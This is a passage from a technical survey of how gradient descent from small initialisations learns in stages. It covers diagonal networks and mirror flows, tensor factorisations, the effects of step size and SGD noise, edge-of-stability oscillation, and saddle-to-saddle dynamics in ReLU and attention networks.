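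Take a coordinate with three weights that start at ε times (a₀, b₀, c₀), where c₀ is the smallest in absolute value and a₀ and b₀ are positive. While all coefficients are tiny, the slope g is nearly constant, and the differences a² − c² and b² − c² never change. The equations then reduce to one for c alone, and the time until the coordinate reaches ordinary size is

(distance)/(ε|g|)

Zhao and colleagues call the numerator a distance because it depends only on where the weights start. To become positive, the coordinate has to cover

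∫ dx / (√(x² + a₀² − c₀²) √(x² + b₀² − c₀²)),  from c₀ to infinity

To become negative, it covers the rest of the line, from c₀ down to minus infinity. Three starts show the effect:

| Starting direction | Distance to a positive value | Distance to a negative value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| (√2, √2, 1) | 0.79 | 2.36 |

The algorithm for two layers still applies, with these distances in place of the edges at 1 and −1. Training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weighted ℓ₁ norm, where each coefficient's absolute value is weighted by its distance. A coordinate that starts at (2, 2, 0) has half the penalty of one that starts at (1, 1, 0), however small ε is. A coordinate that starts at (√2, √2, 1) has a penalty three times as large for negative values as for positive ones.

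With three layers, doubling a coordinate's starting weights halves its waiting time, whereas with two layers the effect is negligible for small ε. An uneven start mattered for the same reason in Li and colleagues' deep factorisation, where a little random noise let the matrix rotate towards the strongest mode, which a diagonal network cannot do.

The different penalties can change which features the network selects. In a problem with two examples and four features, the least-ℓ₁ fit uses the third and fourth features, with coefficients 1.43 and −0.20. Halving the penalty on the first feature gives an equally sparse solution that uses the first and fourth features instead, with coefficients 1.0 and −0.71.

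The theorem also requires that only one new coordinate reaches its edge at a time. It shows that training passes arbitrarily close to each predicted point, which is weaker than the two-layer theorem's guarantee of convergence at every moment between jumps. The paper's experiment tested a related class of two-layer models, in which nonlinear functions such as a·tanh(a) − (e^b − 1)² replace the products. Starting from 10⁻⁶⁰ in high-precision arithmetic, gradient descent stopped near the predicted values. The theory is for gradient flow, and Matt and Stöger note that large steps combined with noisy gradients act like starting from smaller values.

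### Why matrices behave differently

The explanation so far has depended on the hyperbolic entropy, but Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien showed in August 2026 that the exact form of the potential hardly matters. Their theorem covers mirror flows with a convex quadratic loss and a wide class of potentials, each defined on a closed convex set C of allowed solutions. For coefficients of the form u², C is the set of vectors with no negative entries, and the transformed coordinates are logarithms.

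Training starts near the boundary of C, where the transformed coordinates w are very large. Dividing both w and time by the initial size of w has the same effect as dividing the potential by that size. As that size grows, the potential tends to zero inside C and stays infinite outside, so the limiting dynamics depend only on the shape of C. In this limit, the solution x at each moment has the lowest loss among the points of C that maximise the dot product with w.

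For vectors without negative entries, every wᵢ is negative or zero, and the largest possible dot product is zero. An entry xᵢ can therefore be positive only where wᵢ has reached zero, which reproduces the gauges. The theorem also covers proportions that add up to 1, where only the entries with the largest wᵢ can be positive. For diagonal networks, the theorem removes the assumption of general position but gives a weaker form of convergence. The loss approaches the predicted staircase on average over time.

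The rule gives a different result when C contains the symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien used a potential for which the transformed coordinate is the matrix logarithm. The rank again increases in steps, because the solution X can be nonzero only in directions where W, the rescaled logarithm, has reached zero. A vector has finitely many possible sets of active coordinates, so the best fit stays fixed until the set changes. With matrices, the available subspace can rotate continuously without a change in rank, and the best fit moves with it.

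In simulations with eight-by-eight matrices, starting from 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the loss dropped sharply whenever a new eigenvalue appeared and continued to fall slowly in between. This is incremental learning without saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because the solution keeps moving between jumps.

It is also different from training a factorisation UUᵀ. Write D for the negative gradient of the loss, as before. Up to a constant factor in time, the two flows are

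mirror flow: d(log X)/dt = 2D,  factorisation: dX/dt = DX + XD

They agree when X and D commute, which includes the diagonal case, but otherwise they generally differ. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien ran both on the same problem with four random seeds. The rank rose in steps in every run, but the intermediate solutions, the order of the eigenvalues and the timing could differ.

Diagonal networks are thus a special case of both mirror flows and matrix factorisations. Their exact theory comes from mirror flows, so Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien warn against extending it to matrix factorisations. For example, a diagonal network with a symmetrical start ends training at the least-ℓ₁ fit as α goes to zero, but the corresponding nuclear norm conjecture for matrices is false.

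## Tensor factorisation: when the starting weights decide the order

A tensor is an array of numbers, and its order is the number of indices it has. A vector has order one, a matrix has order two, and a table of ratings by user, film and time of day has order three. A factorised tensor of order three or more follows the same growth equation as a deep linear network. But with tensors, random differences between the starting weights can determine which component the model learns first, however small the initialisation scale.

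### Rank without singular values

Three vectors a, b and c define a rank-one tensor whose entry (i, j, k) is aᵢbⱼcₖ. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. For example, a 2-by-2-by-2 tensor with a 1 at (1, 1, 1), a 1 at (2, 2, 2) and zeros elsewhere has rank two. For matrices, this definition gives the ordinary rank.

The 2-by-2-by-2 tensor with 1 at (1, 1, 1), −1 at (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1), and zeros elsewhere has rank three if the vectors must be real and rank two if they can be complex. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, show that real tensors of rank two can bring the squared error down as close to 1 as we like but never reach it. As the error approaches 1, their vectors grow without bound.

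In general, tensors also have no counterpart of the singular value decomposition, so there is no predefined list of modes to learn. Many theorems therefore assume that the target is a sum of rank-one terms in which the vectors for each index are orthogonal to one another.

### Completing a tensor with a network that multiplies

Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, studied a model that adds up R components, each a product of N vectors. They explain why using this model to fill in a tensor's missing entries amounts to training a simple nonlinear network. If the task is to predict a number from N inputs, each with a few possible values, then every combination of inputs corresponds to one entry of a tensor of order N, and the training examples are the observed entries. For example, a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels corresponds to one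 entry of a tensor with 10,000 indices, each of which takes two values.

To compute an entry, each hidden unit looks up one weight for each of the N inputs and multiplies these weights together. The network then adds up the hidden units' products. With two inputs, this is matrix factorisation.

The size σ of a component is the product of the lengths of its N vectors. Gradient flow keeps the differences between their squared lengths constant, so vectors that start equally long stay equally long, with squared length σ^(2/N). The growth rate of σ is a sum of N terms, one for the movement of each vector, and each term contains the squared lengths of the other N − 1. Therefore

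dσ/dt = Nσ^(2−2/N) · γ

where γ is the rate at which the loss falls as the component grows in its current direction. The order N appears exactly where depth appeared in the equation for deep linear networks. But σ was then a singular value of the whole product matrix, to which all the hidden units contributed. Here it belongs to a single hidden unit.

Razin and colleagues tested the model on a 10-by-10-by-10-by-10 tensor of rank 5, with 2,000 of its 10,000 entries observed. The model had 1,000 components, enough to represent any tensor of that size. From small random weights, components grew one after another, and only five moved far from zero. The learned tensor reconstructed the target accurately. With fewer observed entries, training ended at a rank below 5.

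Their theorem shows that if the initialisation is small enough, the model starts training on a rank-one path and follows it for any chosen length of time. The theorem requires the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors and so keeps the gradient constant while the tensor is near zero. One component must also start larger than the others. For order three, if the loss falls half as fast along that component's direction as along the gradient, its vectors must start more than twice as long as those of any other component. It then grows away from zero first, even if another component points in the direction where the loss falls fastest. Ordinary random initialisations rarely satisfy this condition, because random vectors of the same dimension have similar lengths. Li and colleagues needed no such condition for matrices.

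Low tensor rank also seems to suit real data. Razin and colleagues converted the images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, to black and white, then looked for predictors that separate one class from the rest. Rank-one tensors fitted these tasks accurately but could hardly fit the same data when the labels were shuffled or the images were replaced with noise. The experiment searched for the best predictor of each rank, so it doesn't show which rank training would reach by itself.

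### Combining the inputs in stages

The network above multiplies all its inputs in one step. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Razin, Maman and Cohen, 2022) extends the growth law to factorisations that combine the indices along a tree. With four indices, for example, a binary tree joins 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, then joins the two pairs. These factorisations correspond to deep convolutional networks in which each layer multiplies signals from neighbouring patches of the input.

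Every junction of the tree has its own components, and each component follows the same law, with N replaced by the number of vectors in that component. In a binary tree, each component has three vectors, two for the branches below and one for the link above, so the exponent is 4/3 at every junction, even if the whole tensor has thousands of indices.

The matching notion of rank comes from splitting the indices into two groups and forming a matrix with a row for each setting of the first group and a column for each setting of the second. The rank of this matrix measures how strongly the groups depend on each other. Learning few components at each junction keeps these ranks low, so the network mostly relates nearby parts of an image. Razin and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have difficulty with distant relationships partly because of training, not just architecture. They added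 a penalty that favours higher ranks, which significantly improved two standard image networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, on tasks that depend on distant regions.

The growth law does not cover those two networks, which do not multiply their inputs in this way. Even for the tree model, Razin and colleagues did not prove that training minimises the hierarchical rank and left that to future work.

### A head start that never wears off

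Suppose that all the weights linking a component to a target direction of strength s have the same value x. While x is small,

order 2: dx/dt = sx,  order 3: dx/dt = sx²

As in linear networks with two and three layers, the take-off times from x₀ are about ln(1/x₀)/s and 1/(sx₀). Now take two components, one for a target of strength 1 with starting weight e, and one for a target of strength 0.8 with starting weight 1.5e:

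| e | Order 2, strong | Order 2, weak | Order 3, strong | Order 3, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 100 | 83 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 10,000 | 8,333 |

For order two, the weak component's larger start shortens its take-off time by a fixed ln(1.5)/0.8, or about 0.5 units. The advantage of greater strength grows as e shrinks, so the strong component comes first once e is below about 0.13. For order three, the take-off times are 1/e for the strong component and 0.83/e for the weak one. Both scale in the same way, so the weak component comes first for every small e.

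The order of learning also depends on the starting weights in deep diagonal networks, and it can in some attention models. In deep matrix factorisation, a little random noise removed this dependence by letting the weights turn towards the strongest mode. Tensor components also turn, but not always towards the strongest target.

*Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for symmetric tensors of order four with perpendicular target directions, a tiny component turns towards the target with the largest product of strength and squared starting overlap. If the strengths are 1 and 0.8 and the component starts in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the products are 0.36 and 0.51, so it turns towards the weaker target. Power iteration on a matrix with these strengths would instead find the stronger target from almost any start.

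### Training as greedy matching

Yarotsky and colleagues worked out the whole training path for a class of tensors of order three or more. Their theorem assumes that:

- the target is diagonal, meaning a sum of rank-one pieces whose vectors are perpendicular to one another for each index
- the model sees the whole target and trains by gradient flow on the squared error
- each model component has a separate vector for each index, and all weights start as independent Gaussian numbers multiplied by σ
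- σ goes to zero while the sizes of the model and the target stay fixed.

Each pair of one model component and one target component has a time at which the model component would reach ordinary size in that target direction if nothing else existed. For order N, these times are measured in units of σ^(−(N−2)) and are inversely proportional to the target component's strength. The order of learning is found by going through the pairs from the earliest time to the latest and accepting each pair if neither of its members belongs to a pair already accepted.

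Suppose the model has three components, A, B and C, and the target has the same two strengths as before. If the three weights for each strength start equal, their learning timescale is 1 divided by the product of the strength and the starting weight.

| Model component | Start on strong target | Clock | Start on weak target | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
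| C | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 3.13 |

A and the weak target have the earliest clock, so A learns that target at 0.83. A is then fitting the weak target, so it can't learn the strong one at 1.00, and B has no weak target left to learn at 1.04. C learns the strong target at 1.25. The loss falls from 0.82 to 0.5 when A learns the weak target, then to zero when C learns the strong one. With σ = 0.001, these drops come after 833 and 1,250 units of ordinary time.

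As σ shrinks, the model converges to this staircase uniformly over any period that avoids the jumps. Fitting one target removes it from the error but leaves the perpendicular targets unchanged, so after a jump the remaining pairs continue to grow from where they are instead of starting over. The gauges in diagonal networks keep their values for the same reason.

Unequal starting weights make the clocks harder to calculate, but with Gaussian weights every clock is finite with probability 1, even for pairs whose three weights have a negative product. These pairs shrink until their smallest weight changes sign, and then they grow.

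Unlike the single hidden unit of a two-layer linear network, a component that has learned the weak target cannot later switch to the strong one. For order three, if the component's weights have a small part x in the direction of the strong target, the pull towards that target is x² and the pull back is about 0.74x, so a small x shrinks to zero. If the model has fewer components than the target, each one learns a single target component, not necessarily one of the strongest, so training can end with a worse fit than the best one the model can represent.

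### Learning to add on a clock face

The theorem applies exactly to modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. On a clock face, p is 12 and 9 + 5 gives 2. The target tensor is 1 wherever the third index equals the sum of the first two modulo p, and 0 elsewhere. In the Fourier basis, which consists of waves of different frequencies, this tensor is diagonal, with p components of equal strength √p.

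If the weights are complex and all frequencies have equal strength, the random starting weights alone decide the order in which the frequencies are learned. The loss curve still becomes predictable as p grows. With as many model components as frequencies, the share of frequencies still to be learned is 1/(1 + s), where s is the average number of clocks that have run out per model component, including the clocks of rejected pairs. Half the frequencies have therefore been learned when s = 1.

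The many small steps also happen close together in time. For p = 128 and σ = 0.005, the formula for large p predicts that the loss falls from 80 to 20 per cent of its initial value between times 11.2 and 14.2. A simulation closely followed the predicted curve.

With real weights, pairs of frequencies form blocks like the tensor above that has rank three over the real numbers. In a simulation with p = 5, each block took three steps, which removed a quarter, then half, then a quarter of its share of the loss. The steps of different blocks alternated. Yarotsky and colleagues state a conjecture about such cascades but do not prove it.

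Their large-p result takes σ to zero before letting p grow, so it does not show how small σ must be for a given p. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) studies diagonal targets with equal strengths in the limit of large tensors and models. It reports that the loss curve depends in a complex way on how the tensor size, the model size and the variance of the starting weights scale together.

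Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024) had already found a similar selection rule in *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, where they try to recover several perpendicular directions hidden in noisy tensors. Their model keeps its vectors at length one, so the quantity that starts small is the overlap between a random vector and a hidden direction. For tensors of order three or more, the strengths of the directions and the starting overlaps together determine which vector finds which direction. Each time a vector finds a direction, this suppresses the competing overlaps and lets the next overlap grow. For matrices whose directions have sufficiently different strengths, the vectors recover the directions in the correct order.

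Noise can prevent gradient flow from finding some directions, a limit that does not appear in the matching theorem. In a simulation with signal strengths of 2, 1 and 0.1 from *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo, 2024), gradient flow found the first two directions but never the third.

### When the strongest still comes first

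In experiments by Ge and colleagues, the target had five perpendicular components, each 1.2 times as strong as the next, and the model had 50 components with a starting length of 10⁻¹⁵. In all five runs, training fitted the target components in the more familiar order, from strongest to weakest. This resembles deflation, a standard method that finds the largest component of a tensor, subtracts it and repeats.

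The difference comes from the form of the model, in which Ge and colleagues divide each component by the squared length of its vector to speed up training. The random start still decides which target each component turns towards. Once a component has turned towards a target of strength s, its size grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, as in a two-layer matrix factorisation. Growing from a small starting size x₀ therefore takes time proportional to ln(1/x₀)/s, so stronger targets are learned first if the start is tiny and every target has attracted at least one component.

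They proved that training recovers any target with perpendicular components this way, with high probability, if the model has enough components. The proof needs two changes to gradient flow: a small penalty on the weights and a periodic restart of all components that are still small.

The penalty helps because a component can drift away from a target it has nearly reached. If a large and a small component both lie close to the target but deviate from it in opposite directions, moving the small one further away may improve their sum. The proof therefore tracks both the average of all the components near a target and each component separately.

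### Components that split

Targets whose components are not perpendicular can break the one-at-a-time pattern. Ge and colleagues ran Greedy Low-Rank Learning on such a target, of order four and rank 5, to find the saddles. They then trained a model with 50 components from a starting length of 10⁻⁶⁰. After fitting the first direction, training left the greedy path and stayed far from all its saddles until near the end. Two large components that pointed the same way at step 400 had a correlation of only 0.48 at step 550. Increasing the number of components to 1,000 and reducing the starting length to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ did not restore the greedy path.

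A short calculation shows why splitting matters for tensors. Let two components p split into p + δq and p − δq. In a matrix factorisation, the mixed terms cancel:

(p + δq)(p + δq)ᵀ + (p − δq)(p − δq)ᵀ = 2ppᵀ + 2δ²qqᵀ

The split has the same effect as adding a small new column along q, which the greedy algorithm also allows. For order four, the sum keeps terms that contain p twice and q twice, which a new component along q cannot supply. Such terms can appear in the error only when the target's components are not perpendicular. The greedy algorithm begins with a single component in the first direction, so it has no pair to split.

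### Three indices, but only two factors

The lasting influence of the starting weights comes from multiplying three or more weights together, but a tensor with three indices can be factorised without doing this. Tubal factorisation treats an order-three tensor as a matrix whose entries are short vectors, called tubes. It multiplies two such matrices in the usual way, except that tubes combine by circular convolution, so each entry of the resulting tube is a sum of products of one entry from each tube. After a Fourier transform along the tubes, this becomes an ordinary matrix product at each frequency. The tubal rank of a tensor is the largest rank among its matrices at these frequencies.

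Karnik, Veselovska and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent*, extended Stöger and Soltanolkotabi's matrix-sensing theory to this model. They write the tensor as the tubal product of U and its transpose, where U has at least three times as many columns as the true tubal rank. If the measurements satisfy a tubal version of restricted isometry, gradient descent from small random weights recovers the target with much the same guarantee as for matrices, including the exponent of 21/16 on α in the error bound.

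The measurements mix the frequencies, so the proof cannot treat each frequency as a separate matrix problem. *The power of small initialization in noisy low-tubal-rank tensor recovery* (2026) adds noise to the measurements and finds that the error depends on the true tubal rank, regardless of how many columns U has. An earlier guarantee, for a different initialisation, weakened with each extra column.

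## What large steps and noisy gradients change

Most of the theorems so far describe gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps and computes every gradient from all the data. Practical training takes finite steps and usually estimates each gradient from a batch, a small random selection of the training examples. This is called stochastic gradient descent. Full-batch descent also takes finite steps, but it computes each gradient from all the data.

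Finite steps break the conservation law behind much of the theory. In the two-weight model, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. With E for the error s − ab, one step of size η changes a to a + ηEb and b to b + ηEa, so

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²E²) · old (a² − b²)

A single small step barely reduces a² − b², but the reductions accumulate for as long as the error lasts. At a step size of 0.001, ten units of time with E = 1 take 10,000 steps and reduce a² − b² by 1 per cent. At a step size of 0.1, they take only 100 steps but reduce it by 63 per cent.

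### The order survives finite steps

If a mode's two weights, a and b, both equal w, a² − b² stays zero. Each step then multiplies w by 1 + η(s − w²), which is close to 1 + ηs while w is tiny. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved that a two-layer linear network with such a start still learns its modes one after another. Their proof needed more than the argument that small steps stay close to gradient flow, because that argument covers only a fixed stretch of time and the wait for each mode grows without limit as the initialisation approaches zero.

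Their theorem assumes that the start is aligned with the target, that all modes start at the same size w₀, and that w₀ goes to zero. The directions in which the inputs vary must also coincide exactly with the input directions of the modes. Finally, the step size must satisfy

η < 1/(2s₁),  η < 2(s − s′)/s²,  η < (s − s′)/(2s′²)

where s₁ is the largest strength and s > s′ are any two neighbouring ones. Under these conditions, a mode of strength s appears after about ln(1/w₀)/(ηs) steps, as gradient flow predicts. By then all stronger modes are complete and all weaker ones are still near zero.

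The bound with s₁ prevents overshooting. The other two depend on the gaps between strengths. For strengths 3 and 1, any η below 0.167 is small enough, but for 3 and 2.7 it must be below 0.021. Gidel and colleagues explain that with larger steps the algorithm could not distinguish such modes. The multiplication rule suggests that, in the aligned network, the gap conditions matter more for predicting when modes are learned than for preserving their order. At η = 0.1, the weights of the mode of strength 3 grow at a rate of ln(1.3)/0.1, or 2.62 per unit of time, instead of 3. This is slower than the weaker mode's rate of 2.7 under gradient flow, so the predicted timing is wrong. But the weaker mode also slows, to 2.39, so the stronger one is still learned first.

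Gidel and colleagues also measured how far real image data depart from the condition on directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The departure was 0.028 for MNIST, 0.030 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection. The departure from whitened inputs was about 0.7 for all three, so the condition on directions is much more realistic. But the theorem for finite steps requires a departure of exactly zero, and only the version for gradient flow allows a small one. Training a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs, meets the condition exactly. In a simulation with five underlying factors, the two-layer autoencoder learned them in distinct steps, but plain regression did not.

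### Why noise acts like a smaller start

In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient is a product uv, and the same algebra applies to each coordinate. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the coefficient, every step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g². This quantity starts at 2α², and α determines which perfect fit training reaches. Finite steps therefore leave each coordinate with an effective starting scale α∞, where

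α∞² = α² · (product of 1 − η²g² over all steps)

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) proved in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* that if training reaches a perfect fit, the solution minimises the same potential as under gradient flow, except that α∞ replaces α and there is a correction, which is negligible for small α. This holds for any sequence of step sizes and batches. They also proved that training does reach a perfect fit if the step sizes are below a bound that depends on the data.

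If η²g² adds up to 4.6 over training in every coordinate, α∞² is about a hundred times smaller than α², so a start at 0.1 acts like a start at 0.01. In the earlier example with one data point, that change reduced the unwanted coefficient from 0.069 to 0.007.

Random batches increase this sum. The slope from a batch equals the full-batch slope on average, but its average square exceeds the square of the full-batch slope by the variance of the noise. If noise pushes a coefficient up at one step and down equally at the next, the pushes nearly cancel, but both shrink u² − v².

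Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, found the effect in a continuous-time model where random fluctuations imitate the noise from training on single examples. They proved that, with high probability and for small enough steps, the model started at scale α converges to the solution that noiseless training would reach from a smaller scale, α∞. The logarithm of α/α∞ is proportional to the step size and to the area under the training loss curve. The more slowly the loss falls, the smaller α∞ is and the closer the solution is to the least-ℓ₁ fit.

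The proof depends on the form of the noise. Batch noise in the gradient is always a combination of the training inputs, and it disappears when the model fits the training data perfectly. Noise added independently to every weight would not lead to the same minimisation problem.

Simulations of stochastic descent agree with the model. Using data with 40 examples and 100 features, of which five mattered, Pesme and colleagues ran stochastic descent from α = 0.01, calculated α∞ from the loss curve, and then ran full-batch descent from α∞. Both runs reached approximately the same solution. Adding random errors to the training outputs made the loss fall even more slowly and gave even sparser solutions, although too much added error can prevent convergence.

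How much a smaller effective initialisation helps depends on the data. Under the rate Matt and Stöger proved for two layers, it brings the solution only slightly closer to the least-ℓ₁ fit when their constant ρ is near 1.

Both theorems describe where training ends, but neither proves that the plateaus and jumps along the way still occur. If they do, the plateaus should last somewhat longer, because a coordinate has further to grow if its effective initialisation shrinks before it activates.

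### When large steps help and when they harm

Larger steps also shrink the effective start. For Gaussian inputs, Even and colleagues proved that the reduction, summed over all coordinates, is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. Their simulations used 20 examples with 30 features, three of which mattered, and started from α = 0.1. As the step size increased, the test error of stochastic descent fell and that of full-batch descent rose, even though the smaller effective start should have made the full-batch solutions sparser too. Both changes in test error were largest just below the largest step size at which training still converged.

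The difference comes from how the reduction is spread over the coordinates. For small α, the penalty on coordinate i is roughly ln(1/αᵢ) times the absolute value of its coefficient. If the effective starting value αᵢ of one coordinate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and the others stay at 0.1, its penalty rises from 2.3 to 6.9 per unit of coefficient, three times that of the others. Training then favours solutions that make little use of that coordinate, even if its true coefficient is large.

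Full-batch descent puts the extra penalty on the wrong coordinates, those whose true coefficients are nonzero. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, the first three true coefficients are 1 and the rest are zero. At the start of training with plenty of data, the full-batch slope is close to −1 for the first three coordinates and close to 0 for the others. The squared slopes are therefore close to 1 and 0, so the effective starting values shrink only for the useful coordinates. A slope computed from a single example is much noisier, and its square averages 5 for the useful coordinates and 3 for the others. The penalties then rise almost evenly, and the solution moves towards the ordinary least-ℓ₁ fit.

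This explanation is only partly proved. Even and colleagues derived the pattern of the initial slopes but could not follow the squared slopes throughout training. They rely instead on simulations, in which the first few steps largely determined how the reduction was distributed.

### Diagonal networks with more layers

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extend this kind of analysis to any number of layers. An earlier analysis of deeper networks compared each finite step with gradient flow, so it needed exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut instead write each step as a mirror-descent step, the finite version of mirror flow, plus a correction of order η².

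Their full-batch theorem for coefficients that cannot be negative shows that training converges to the solution for a slightly different start. With three layers and all of a coordinate's weights starting at w₀, the effective value w̃₀ satisfies

1/w̃₀ = 1/w₀ + δ

For a given start, the corrections δ are at most proportional to the largest step. Each correction is positive, so the effective start is again smaller than the real one.

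With three layers, 1/w̃₀ is also the coordinate's penalty in the limit of small weights. If w₀ is 0.01 and δ is 10 for one coordinate and 0 for another, their penalties are 110 and 100. With two layers, the penalty depends only on the logarithm of the starting weight, so the same 10 per cent difference in effective weights would change the penalty by about 2 per cent. Uneven corrections therefore matter more in deeper networks, as do uneven starting weights. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut also treat stochastic gradient descent and coefficients of either sign. In their experiments, training still worked with larger steps than the theorem allows.

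### Noise follows the growth of each mode

For deep linear networks, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* asks what noise does to the stages themselves. It uses a continuous-time model of stochastic descent with whitened Gaussian inputs and new examples at every step. If the weights stay balanced and aligned with the target, each mode follows its own random equation. Without errors in the training outputs, the variance that noise adds to a mode of size σ per unit of time is

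2(η/B) · [Nσ^(2−2/N)(s − σ)]²

where B is the batch size and N the number of layers. The expression in square brackets is the growth rate of the mode under gradient flow. Noise is therefore weak on the plateau, strongest when the mode is growing fastest, and zero once the mode is complete. The peak comes at 0.5s for two layers and 0.6s for four.

In simulations of a four-layer network with modes of strengths 1, 0.7 and 0.4, the measured noise peaked close to where the formula predicts, although the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. The paper presents this peak as a predictor of when a mode will be fully learned, but the peak comes late, when the mode is already about half learned and the loss is visibly falling.

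Random errors in the outputs can remove the peak. In a two-layer network, the formula has a peak only if the standard deviation of these errors is at most half the mode's strength. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a mode of strength 1 still shows a peak, but for a mode of strength 0.4 the noise rises to its final level without peaking. The mode then keeps fluctuating around its target.

The order of learning did not change in simulations. A six-layer network learned five modes from strongest to weakest with both methods, though stochastic descent took longer. This evidence is experimental, and it comes without a theorem ruling out a different order. The continuous-time model also mispredicts the speed of learning. In one comparison, a simulation of the model learned all the modes in 30 units of time, while stochastic descent needed 200.

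These results are compatible with the sparser solutions that noise produces in diagonal networks, where many solutions fit the data perfectly. Here, an unlimited supply of new examples determines the whole target, so noise can change the speed of training but cannot lead to a different perfect fit.

### Steps too large to settle

Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the step size times the largest curvature there is at most 2. In the two-weight model, the curvature at a perfect fit is a² + b². For s = 1, it is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.5, training cannot settle at (2, 0.5). It overshoots back and forth, and a² − b² keeps shrinking while the error is nonzero. The weights move towards a more balanced fit, where the curvature is lower. Researchers call this regime, in which training oscillates at the limit set by its step size,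 the edge of stability.

A balanced fit has curvature 2s, the lowest possible. If ηs is greater than 1, even this fit is unstable, and the weights have nowhere to settle. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, worked out what happens for a target of rank one and two factors with one column each. The theorem covers almost every start in an explicit region, which includes all sufficiently small weights when ηs is below 2. If ηs < 1, training converges to a perfect fit. If ηs is between 1 and √5 − 1, or about 1.24, the weights become balanced and the product ab ends up alternating between two values:

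ab = s · [1 + ηs ± √((ηs − 1)(ηs + 3))]/(2ηs)

At ηs = 1.05, these are 0.76s and 1.19s.

Convergence proofs usually track the loss, but here the loss can rise as well as fall, so Moon uses a family of nested regions instead. For two single weights, these are ellipses in the plane of a and b that shrink towards a segment of the line a = b. If an ellipse is within the range that the step size allows, each step from its edge lands strictly inside it, unless the gradient there is already zero. Progress towards balance therefore never reverses, even when the fit keeps oscillating.

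Moon's theorem covers a single mode, but in an exactly aligned two-layer network each mode follows the two-weight equations separately. With strengths 3 and 1 and a step size of 0.35, ηs is 1.05 for the strong mode and 0.35 for the weak one. From a tiny start, the strong mode rises first and then alternates between 2.29 and 3.57, so the loss on the plateau alternates between 0.66 and 0.76 instead of staying at 0.5. Later the weak mode rises and settles at 1, which lowers the loss by 0.5, so the stages are still visible despite the oscillation.

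In diagonal networks with fewer examples than features, the oscillation can also change the solution. Even and colleagues suggest, as insight rather than proof, that full-batch descent first follows gradient flow towards the sparse fit, where the curvature is too high for its step size. Only the coordinates in use can oscillate there, because a coordinate whose two weights are both near zero has almost no slope. The useful coordinates therefore lose most of their effective start, and their penalties rise. In a simulation with 50 examples and 100 features, two of which mattered, the two useful coefficients oscillated and drifted towards zero until the curvature was low enough for training to settle. With stochastic descent at a similarly extreme step size, the fluctuations spread evenly over all coordinates.

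## From linear models to ReLU networks and attention: a common mechanism

Practical networks apply nonlinear functions between their layers, so the equations for modes, coordinates and components no longer describe their training. Many still learn in steps when their weights start small. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) trace these steps to layers that add up the outputs of many interchangeable units, which linear and nonlinear networks both have. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolution kernel (a small pattern of weights that slides across an image) or an attention head (the part of a transformer that relates the items in a sequence to one another).

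### A narrow network inside a wide one

A small nonlinear example uses ReLU units. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a unit with input weights u and output weight v contributes v·max(0, u·x) to the network's output. Suppose the network should return 1 for the input (1, 0.5) and −1 for the input (−1, 2), and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

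A network with one unit can fit only one of these examples, because the sign of v fixes the sign of its output. If it fits the second, with u pointing along (−1, 2), it outputs 0 for the first because the two inputs are perpendicular, and the loss is 0.5.

A two-unit network can compute the same function as a one-unit network in several ways. The second unit can have all its weights at zero, or the two units can have 0.6 and 0.8 times the original unit's weights. Input and output weights multiply, so in the second case the units supply 0.36 and 0.64 of the output. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the slope of the loss is zero in the one-unit network, it is also zero at all such points in the two-unit network (for ReLU, taking its slope at zero to be zero). The result holds at any depth, so every stationary point of a narrow network has a matching one in every wider network of the same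 architecture.

This point is a saddle if the second unit is silent, because giving that unit a small positive response to the first input lowers the loss. If both units contribute to the output, the point is a local minimum, because both output weights are negative and no small change can make the output for the first input positive. In linear networks, these inherited points are always saddles if a wider network can fit the data better. In other architectures they are saddles under mild conditions, with exceptions such as the local minimum above.

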